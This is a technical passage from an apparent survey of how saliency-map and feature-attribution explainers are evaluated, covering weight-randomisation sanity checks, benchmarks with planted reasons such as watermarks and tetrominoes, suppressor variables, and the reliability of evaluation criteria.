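An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps for the same photographs and found it strikingly similar to some, especially those from guided backpropagation. The edges also fell on parts of the object that seemed relevant to the predicted class. The researchers warn that an observer who takes such edges for an explanation risks confirmation bias.

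Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, and to the same network with random weights. The two heatmaps were almost indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the trained network's heatmap convincing would have had the same reason to believe the random network's.

A very small network shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

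$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient usually changes with it. A random filter therefore produces visible edges too.

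An explainer whose heatmaps look like edge detection may still be sensitive to the model, since the network itself may rely on edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, an explainer whose heatmaps can look this way, and tests it on 100 ImageNet photographs before and after fully randomising the network. The average correlation between the old and new heatmaps was 0.278, and the selected regions had an IoU of only 0.042, so the edges in the heatmaps evidently depended on the learned weights.

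### Why some explainers lose track of the later layers

Sixt and colleagues studied explainers that send the class score back through the network by a special rule instead of using the ordinary gradient. One common rule follows only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition uses it, as do one version of LRP and the excitation backpropagation method that Zhang and colleagues tested in the pointing game. Under this rule, the heatmap is a product

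$$\phi = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v ,$$

where $v$ selects the class and each matrix $Z_l$ distributes the relevance of one layer over the layer before it. None of the matrices has a negative entry.

In an example network with two neurons in every layer, each step backwards passes 70% of the first neuron's relevance to the first neuron of the earlier layer and 30% to the second. Of the second neuron's relevance, 40% goes to the first neuron of the earlier layer and 60% to the second. An explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and one for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

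| Layers passed | Explanation for "cat" | Explanation for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers the two explanations are almost the same. Each step takes a weighted average, and repeating this removes the difference between the starting vectors. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class and the last layers can then change only the heatmap's overall scale, and normalising the heatmap for display removes that difference.

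The theorem concerns infinitely long products, so the measurements on real networks matter more. On 200 images, Sixt and colleagues compared each explainer's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the explainers affected by the problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, a version of LRP gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

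DeepLIFT was the only modified rule Sixt and colleagues tested whose heatmaps still depended on the later layers. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's heatmaps also stopped depending on the later layers. The basic LRP rule was not affected either, but in networks of this kind it is equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the input. Claims that LRP fails should therefore specify which rule was used.

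*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that such theories describe known failures without predicting new ones. It proposes that these heatmaps show which information in the input the network used, rather than scoring individual features. That might explain why they have helped to reveal shortcuts. But a heatmap that is the same for a cat and a spaniel can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

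### Noise scores well, and a correct heatmap may hardly change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test contradicted removal tests. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the regions each method marked as important with blurred copies, and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation does worse than both on the randomisation test. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. However, their two main objections to the randomisation test can be checked without relying on their experiment.

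The first objection is that random noise gets an excellent score. For two patches $A$ and $B$ in the same position, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If an explainer returned fresh noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues had already compared real heatmaps with noise to calibrate their measures, and all four came out at almost exactly zero. In the randomisation test that counts as the greatest possible sensitivity to the model. Gradients of deep networks are known to resemble noise, which may account for part of their good results.

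The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a correct heatmap will leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the input to the randomised layers. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally large, but one has activations ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution to a random neuron is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives only about a 3% chance that the weak group's is larger.

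Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should therefore change little, and an explainer could improve its score on the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

This is a good defence of heatmaps that stay similar when a few top layers are random, but a much weaker one when every layer is random, because the network has then lost everything it learned. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the similarity score only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare explainers that pass.

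### When the random network has the same explanation

Even full randomisation can mislead if the trained and random networks rely on the same part of the image. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that both networks may respond mainly to the digit in a picture of a handwritten digit, since nothing else is there. Similar heatmaps would then be correct for both. They treat the task as a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers explain.

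They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to attend to something a random network would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained the network to recognise whether a digit was complete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and a second to identify the addition. In a third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

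On these tasks, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation differed clearly between trained and random networks. For the combined photographs, the trained network's heatmap marked only the espresso, while the random network's marked both halves. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation and the gradient both pass the revised test, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing explanation methods.

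Their evidence is mostly example heatmaps, without similarity scores, and they tested only these two explainers. It refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower finding that its heatmaps can stay the same when the last layer changes, because the lower layers may have learned to suppress the irrelevant object. Someone debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier still has reason to avoid guided backpropagation.

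### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two modified tests in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and described them fully in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), adds slight noise to the input 50 times and averages the resulting attributions before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. This removes much of the noise that had made gradient heatmaps look different from each other. The SSIM scores of gradient heatmaps rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation and a positive-only version of LRP hardly moved. The largest gap between explainers shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

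The second, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If $\phi$ is the attribution from the trained network and $\hat\phi$ the one from the fully randomised network, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat\phi) - \xi(\phi)}{\xi(\phi)} .$$

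Suppose 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If randomisation changes this to an even split, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13. An edge detector scores 0 because its output doesn't change.

Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original finding. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked lower still. When the tests were checked for reliability with MetaQuantus, one of the two repaired versions had the highest average in each of 16 settings, though often by a small margin.

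Efficient MPRT has a weakness: it uses the entropy of a histogram, which ignores where values appear in the image. If a heatmap marks the left half of the image before randomisation and the right half afterwards, the explanation has changed completely, but the entropy is the same and the result is 0. The test avoids rewarding noise by measuring the change in entropy rather than the change in the explanation itself, so its reversed ranking is weak evidence that guided backpropagation is more faithful than the gradient.

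Hedström and colleagues also report that every explainer they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if any change is enough. Researchers who follow Binder and colleagues' advice to use the test only as a yes-or-no check must therefore still decide how much change to require.

### Recent use

*Unifying VXAI* lists weight randomisation among the established measures of fidelity, and papers that introduce explainers still report it regularly. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the developers of the explainer SplitLRP randomised the last three layers of a network and got nearly identical heatmaps before and after, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. They cite the test's known shortcomings and treat it as one diagnostic among several.

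*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and uses rank correlation and edge directions to compare heatmaps after full randomisation. Full randomisation addresses the objection about intact lower layers, but replacing SSIM doesn't address the one about noise, since noise also has a rank correlation of about zero with everything else.

Whether an explanation appears to change can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical image model's own heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, which suggests they barely changed. But the top-scoring tenth of image regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth heatmaps without negative values. For example, it is 0.99 for three regions scored $(1.0, 1.1, 0.9)$ and then $(1.1, 0.9, 1.0)$,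 even though the region that ranked first now ranks last.

*LAYER* (2025), a medical study, reports that the average size of its attribution scores dropped significantly after randomisation, and treats this as confirmation that its explanations rely on learned weights. The drop doesn't confirm this, because an edge map multiplied by the class score would also become fainter if a random network returned a smaller class score, yet it would still mark the same edges.

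*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, compares the attributions of the trained model with those of five randomised models, and also compares both sets with the input. The comparison with the input is a useful control because it would reveal an explainer that mostly reproduces the input, even if noise or a change of scale hid this in the first comparison.

### What follows from a pass or a fail

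Passing the randomisation test shows that the attribution depends on the model's weights in a way the chosen measure can detect. Noise computed from the weights would also pass, so a pass is no reason to believe that a particular heatmap is right. An auditor who sees a heatmap highlight a copyright tag would still have to remove the tag and check whether the model's output changed.

A failed test is more informative if the researchers randomised the whole network, kept the attributions' signs where they carry meaning, and chose images for which the two networks should have different explanations. The explainer then produces nearly the same heatmap for a trained model and one that has learned nothing, so its heatmaps on such images can't help anyone debug the model. Otherwise, the failure may be due to the measure, the layers left intact or the task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*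 (2023) also warns against inferring from one failed test that an explainer is insensitive to weights in general.

Sixt and colleagues' comparison between classes avoids several of these difficulties because it uses only one trained network. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the evidence for "cat" and for "dog" should be in different places. An explainer that returns the same heatmap for both has failed to explain at least one of the class scores.

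## Building models and data whose reasons are known in advance

A randomisation test can expose a broken explainer, but it can't confirm that a heatmap is right, because that requires knowing what the model relied on. Experimenters can make a model depend on a feature they choose, the planted reason, and then check whether explainers find it.

An experimenter can add a telltale feature, such as a watermark, to the data, change the labels so that only that feature predicts them, or design the network so that part of the input can't reach the output. Even then the experimenter knows only part of the true explanation, because a model that relies on a watermark may respond to other things too. But partial knowledge is enough to catch large errors in an explanation.

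### Checking that the model depends on the planted feature

A model trained on data with a planted feature may ignore that feature or use others as well. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label. The trained model was accurate when shown only the backgrounds, so the paper treated the background as the only correct attribution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could be accurate when shown only the background, only the animal, or both. An explainer that highlighted the dog would have scored poorly, even though the model could recognise dogs. The house-shaped motifs planted in graph benchmarks had a similar weakness.

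To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues first make the original content less useful. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content can then have an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

Next they alter part of the image according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model with an expected accuracy above $p^*$ must be using the alteration. At $r = 0.5$, the original content predicts the new label no better than a coin flip, so a model that ignored the watermark would have less than a $10^{-40}$ chance of classifying 190 out of 200 test images correctly.

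A model can also use the absence of a watermark. If positive images have one at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, the model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct region every pixel that any of the alterations would change.

### Five explainers on altered bird photographs

For the main experiment, they collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species that a network easily confuses. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar species with random labels, using one of five alterations each time: blur, brightness, hue, noise or a watermark. Of these networks, 70% were more than 95% accurate, and Zhou and colleagues tested five explainers on them. The score was the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the correct region $F$:

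$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}.$$

They expected a share close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, while a uniform heatmap would have scored 40% because the regions covered 40% of the image on average. Explainers often found a watermark more easily than the empty place where one would have been. The share should also have risen during training, as the networks learned to use the alteration, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

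The design does not quite guarantee that the watermark should receive almost 100% of the attribution. Accuracy depends on which class gets the higher score, whereas an attribution divides up the score. Suppose the watermark shifts the score by 10 in one direction or the other and the bird's plumage shifts it by up to 3. The network is always right, but the plumage still deserves some of the attribution. This could account for part of SHAP's missing 31 percentage points.

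Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ towards 1, so that the bird became informative again. They then applied the Shapley value to accuracy to decide how much credit the alteration should get. For a perfect classifier, its share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. Most explainers didn't follow this pattern, which Zhou and colleagues found concerning. But at $r = 1$ the formula still gives the alteration at least half the credit, even though a network could then classify every image correctly while ignoring it. Because the formula measures how useful the alteration is for the task, an explainer that departs from it may still be right about the network, and the results at $r = 0.5$ are much stronger evidence.

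The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. People often treat a network's attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation counts towards the prediction, as an attribution. But the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, so anyone using the weights to find out which words mattered would have missed them. This may be because the network processes the whole review in both directions before it computes the weights, so its representation of "beer" can already contain information about the article in front of it.

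### Rules that combine several objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built more complicated reasons into their benchmark, SMERF. It uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with white objects in random places. Each image contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and a large box, a small box, both or neither. A rule assigns a label to each of the 12 resulting kinds of image, and a network learns the rule from examples.

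Two of the seven rules are simple, such as answering 1 whenever the large box is present. Of the five complex rules, one requires both boxes, and the other four make the relevance of one object depend on another. Because the images are artificial, Kim and colleagues can test the trained network on any number of new images of each kind. If it answers correctly whichever letter is present, they know the letter doesn't affect its answer under that rule. Overall accuracy would be a weaker check because it could hide errors on one kind of image.

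An explainer succeeds on a kind of image if more than half of its attribution lies on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most explainers reached this level on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. All the explainers did worse when an image contained more objects, although the rule was the same. Under the complex rules, averages were mostly below one half. Only one explainer, a version of LRP, succeeded on every kind of image, and only under the two-box rule. Integrated gradients was among the best, yet it highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell the rules apart from its heatmaps.

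The black background probably helped explainers that multiply by the pixel values, because they give no attribution to black pixels, whose value is 0. None of the four explainers that did badly under the simple rules multiplies by the pixel values. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every explainer scored far below one half on its worst kind of image, even under the simple rules.

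Some of the complex rules also leave room for disagreement about the correct explanation. One rule works as follows:

- If both boxes are present, the answer is 1.
- If only the large box is present, the answer is 0.
- If the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for A and 1 for B.

When an image contains only the large box and the letter A, SMERF treats the large box as the reason for the answer 0 and counts attribution on the letter as an error. But the same function can also be described starting from the letter. If the letter is A, the answer is 1 when both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. If it is B, the answer is 0 when only the large box is present and 1 otherwise. On this description, the answer is 0 because the letter is A and the small box is missing. Removing the large box would not change the answer.

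Testing the network's answers can't show which description matches how it works. Under this rule, Kim and colleagues found that every explainer clearly failed on images with only the large box, though when those images contain an A, the failure may be partly due to a flawed target. The explainers also failed on images with both boxes. A flawed target is less likely to explain that failure, at least when the letter is A, because removing either box then changes the answer and removing the letter doesn't.

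### Questions that fix the relevant object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tested explainers on a network that answers questions about pictures. The network was trained on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the heatmap should mark that sphere. A different question about the same picture has a different correct heatmap, so an explainer can't score well just by finding objects. The test also avoids the off-distribution objection because it doesn't require altering the pictures or retraining the network.

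CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 pictures, each with 3 to 10 objects. It also has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects. Arras and colleagues generate each complex question from a small program and use the program's intermediate steps to decide which objects are relevant.

The program's steps don't always determine which objects are relevant. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, then the one sphere among them, and then the other objects of the same size. The relevant object could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the objects of the same size, or all of these plus a large shiny cylinder that the first step selected and the second dropped. Arras and colleagues provide a mask for each interpretation instead of choosing one.

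They use two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ pixels with the highest attribution that fall inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Unlike IoU, mass accuracy doesn't penalise an explainer for marking only part of an object, which may be all the network used.

CLEVR-XAI has a weaker check on the model than SMERF. The grey surface contains no information about the answer, so a network that answers many such questions correctly must be using the objects they ask about. But it may also be using other objects. To decide whether a sphere is tiny, for instance, it might compare the sphere with its neighbours, and a faithful heatmap would then mark them too. Researchers could test this directly by using the picture generator to change only the neighbours and checking whether the network's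 answer stays the same.

Arras and colleagues compared ten explainers and reached some conclusions that contradict earlier studies. They tried ten ways of combining the attributions for red, green and blue into one number per pixel, and reported the best for each explainer and score. They also tuned settings such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad. As they acknowledge, someone explaining an ordinary model has no such benchmark to tune on, so the scores show how well each explainer can do when these choices are made using the known answers.

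### Mosaics

Mosaic tests combine ordinary photographs, on the assumption that the evidence for a class is in the photographs with that label. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class. One of their scores measures the share of positive attribution that falls on these two. The photographs are easy to obtain, but the test doesn't control which features the model relies on.

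Fresz and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by building mosaics from two similar breeds, Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs. The scores were much lower than for cats and sports cars. A low score could mean that the explainer was wrong, or that it correctly showed a network detecting Bernese features in the other breed. The researchers therefore recommend reading the scores together with the model's accuracy. They also note that an explainer can get a perfect score by marking a single pixel in the right photograph.

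Rao and colleagues fixed the main weakness by changing the architecture. They gave each photograph in the mosaic its own classifier, which receives no information from the other photographs. Any attribution for a classifier's output that falls outside its photograph must therefore be wrong, whatever the network has learned. The design can't show whether the attribution inside the photograph is right.

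### A useful feature with no information about the answer

In the designs above, the planted feature predicts the label. A good model can also depend on a feature that, by itself, contains no information about the label, as the linear model did in Hooker and colleagues' check of ROAR. Researchers disagree about whether an explainer should report such a feature.

Suppose the target is $z$, and an unrelated disturbance $n$ gets into the measurements:

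$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n .$$

The best model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly, as the table shows for two values of $z$ and two of $n$.

| z | n | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Someone who sees only $x_2 = 3$ learns nothing about $z$, but the model couldn't remove the disturbance from $x_1$ without $x_2$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

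*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses sex to adjust the marker reading for this difference. A doctor who sees a high attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

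To prevent such conclusions, Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They contrast this with the more common idea that a feature is important if it influences the model. By their definition, only $x_1$ is important, so any importance given to $x_2$ is an error. They tested explainers on linear classifiers of artificial images that contained a signal, a structured disturbance and noise. Most, including LRP, LIME and SHAP, couldn't distinguish the important features from suppressors.

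One method that does is the linear activation pattern, which gives each feature its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output is $z$, so $x_1$ gets the variance of $z$ and $x_2$ gets zero. The model's weights, by contrast, are 1 and −1, and a change of units could make the second much larger in magnitude than the first.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend the criticism to removal tests. Removing $x_2$ makes the model's predictions worse, so an explainer that marks $x_2$ as important appears faithful. Retraining doesn't help, because nothing else in the data reveals $n$. They conclude that popular explainers and the tests used to validate them have the same flaw.

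### Tetrominoes on a noisy background

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) moved from linear models to neural networks. The label of each image depends on tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. The networks have to tell a T from an L in fixed places, find a T or an L that can appear anywhere in any rotation, or compare the brightness of the two. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can estimate the noise on a shape from the pixels around it, which makes those surrounding pixels suppressors.

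Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers on three kinds of model and counted attribution outside the shapes as an error. Most explainers did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the model beat nearly all of them on two of the four tasks.

Clark and colleagues interpret the results as false attributions, but the accuracy of their models suggests that some of the attributions may be correct. On the simplest task, the linear model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise. A model could achieve this by estimating the noise and subtracting it. If it used pixels outside the shapes to do so, a faithful heatmap should mark those pixels. Clark and colleagues didn't test which pixels the models used, for example by changing the background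 around a shape, so the scores don't show whether the attributions are wrong about the model or mark real suppressors.

They also consider it a problem that equally accurate models get quite different explanations, although explanations should differ if the models solve the task differently.

### Should an explanation report the suppressor?

The case for reporting $x_2$ is very strong if the explanation is meant to describe what the model does. The model returns 1 at the input $(4, 3)$, and changing only $x_2$ to 0 makes it return 4. One of the axioms behind integrated gradients requires that a feature receive some attribution if two inputs differ only in that feature and get different outputs. An explainer that gives $x_2$ zero attribution here violates this axiom.

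According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), people commonly use attributions to learn how a model would behave if the input changed slightly. For this model, part of the answer is that raising $x_2$ lowers the output, which is a reason to report $x_2$. But this isn't a reason to trust any particular explainer, because the paper also proves that attributions from explainers such as SHAP and integrated gradients don't generally answer such questions for more complex models.

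Requiring each important feature to be associated with the target on its own also excludes features that are informative only in combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is heads. Neither coin alone is informative about the label, so neither is important by Wilming and colleagues' definition, although together they determine it completely. XAI-TRIS has a task with this structure, in which the label depends on whether the two shapes are both bright, both dark or different. To allow for such cases, Clark and colleagues also count features as important if they are related to the target "by construction". But a suppressor also helps to determine the target once the other feature is known, so this exception makes it harder to say why suppressors should be excluded.

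Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for instance to delete unused columns, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. They also observe that in an example like this one, changing the disturbance in the real world wouldn't affect the output. If $n$ rises by 1, both columns rise by 1 and the difference stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits the second column and leaves the first alone, so the effect of the disturbance and the effect of the column are separate questions.

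An auditor may need both answers. Suppose $x_2$ encodes an applicant's sex, $x_1$ is a test result that differs between the sexes for irrelevant reasons, and $z$ is the applicant's ability. The model's output, $x_1 - x_2$, doesn't depend on sex. An auditor who sees a high attribution for sex might delete the column. The retrained model would then have to rely on $x_1$ alone, which would introduce the bias the auditor wanted to prevent. An explanation that left out $x_2$ would also mislead, because the auditor wouldn't know that the model needs it.

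Wilming and colleagues are therefore right that a high attribution doesn't show that a feature is related to the target. But people who assume it does are misinterpreting the attribution. An explainer that gives weight to $x_2$ has described the model $x_1 - x_2$ correctly, so a poor score on a suppressor benchmark is not evidence that the explainer is unfaithful.

### From planted reasons to ordinary models

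Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF gives a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well explainers work on real problems. The guess is reasonable, since real images are more cluttered and scores fell when the researchers added photographic backgrounds. But the bound isn't guaranteed to hold. Grad-CAM, for example, may do better on a large object than on a box of 4 by 4 pixels, to which its coarse grid is poorly suited.

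More realistic data also makes it harder to be certain which features a network uses. Zhou and colleagues can be sure that a network uses the watermark when the labels are random, but an ordinary dataset contains genuine evidence for the label too, as the tagged horse photographs did. With that evidence restored, the network can predict the label without the watermark.

If an explainer misses a planted reason that the model has been verified to use, this refutes the claim that it reliably finds what a model uses. Finding the reason supports the explainer mainly for similar models and features. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before analysing a real model, which involves training models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it. A hospital worried about scanner marks could plant one in its own X-rays and train the same kind of network it intends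 to use. Testing the explainer on that network would give much more relevant evidence than a score on black images with white boxes.

### Choosing what to plant

An experimenter's expectations can also determine what counts as the planted reason. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures of artificial cells and "ground-truth" heatmaps designed to match human intuition. Each heatmap is 0.9 on the features meant to distinguish the classes, 0.4 on the rest of the cell and 0 elsewhere.

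For a plain round cell, the program gives 0.9 to the border. But another class has the same kind of cell with a bar across it, so the empty middle distinguishes the two. The networks were 95% to 99% accurate, but that doesn't show that they used the border. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their choice of features is "subject to human judgment". Their targets have the same weakness as an annotator's outline, even though a program draws them. They also confuse faithfulness with plausibility when they object to removal tests on the grounds that what matters most to a model may not be what a person finds relevant.

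A benchmark can favour some explainers even when the model's reasons are verified. Watermarks, boxes and tetrominoes are compact shapes that people notice easily. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP gave a watermark more attribution when it was more visible, but people most need help with artefacts they would overlook. A benchmark with only bold watermarks would make SHAP look more useful than it is. Zhou and colleagues also used blur and hue changes, a step towards less obvious reasons.

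Haufe and colleagues warn that developers who design an explainer before choosing examples to demonstrate it can easily select cases where it works. To guard against this, one team could plant and verify the reason while a second team, which doesn't know the reason, runs the explainers and reports what the model seems to use.

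## How to judge the evaluation criteria themselves

If researchers had a large collection of true explanations, they could test a criterion by checking how well its scores separated correct explanations from incorrect ones. But they would then hardly need the criterion, because they could compare explainers' outputs with the true explanations directly. Without such a collection, judging criteria is hard for the same reason as judging explainers: there is no ground truth to check against.

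Explanations have no ground-truth labels, so nobody can check them the way they would check a model's predictions. That means nobody can check the score that a criterion computes from an explanation either. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the Challenge of Unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*.

One partial solution is to test a criterion on models with planted reasons, as Rawal and colleagues did when they tested AXE on models whose deciding column they knew. But a criterion that works on specially built models may fail on ordinary ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) began by generating images from rules so that they would know the correct heatmaps. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. They therefore tested whether a criterion gives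 consistent results, which doesn't require knowing the true explanations.

### Different criteria, different winners

Psychologists who design tests distinguish validity from reliability. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, while a reliable one gives consistent results. Tests can be reliable without being valid, but Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid criterion must also be reliable.

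They scored four explainers (gradient size, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP) on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They computed AOPC, the average fall in the network's output as pixels are replaced, for two orders of replacement. A high score is good when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, because the output should fall quickly, and a low score is good when the least relevant are replaced first. A third criterion, faithfulness, is the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the falls in output when each pixel is replaced on its own.

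When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the dataset's average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best and gradient times input scored worst. A ranking that puts an edge detector near the top is hard to accept as a ranking of faithfulness.

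Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also give negative scores, so "least relevant first" meant removing the evidence against the class first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output had almost no room to rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, these two explainers did better than random order.

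To see whether a criterion ranks explainers consistently from one image to the next, they treated each image as a judge and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it was that high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and with random colours as well it was 0.13.

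A low alpha means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which explainer will do better on the next image, but it is weaker evidence against the criterion itself. Suppose one explainer is right on half of the images and another is right on the other half. A perfect criterion would reverse its ranking between the halves, so its alpha would be about 0. A criterion that ranked explainers alphabetically would have an alpha of 1, even though it ignored the quality of their explanations.

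The correlations between criteria are more worrying. Across images, the faithfulness score had correlations of only 0 to 0.34 with AOPC when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. The two versions of AOPC were positively correlated, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. High scores are good in one version and bad in the other, so a SHAP heatmap that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Some predictions probably collapse whichever pixels are replaced, so both scores depend more on the image than on the heatmap.

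A criterion does better on another of their reliability tests, which Fresz and colleagues later adapted, if images that score high with one explainer also score high with the others. A criterion that measured only how fragile predictions are would do very well on that test.

### A proof that three criteria can conflict

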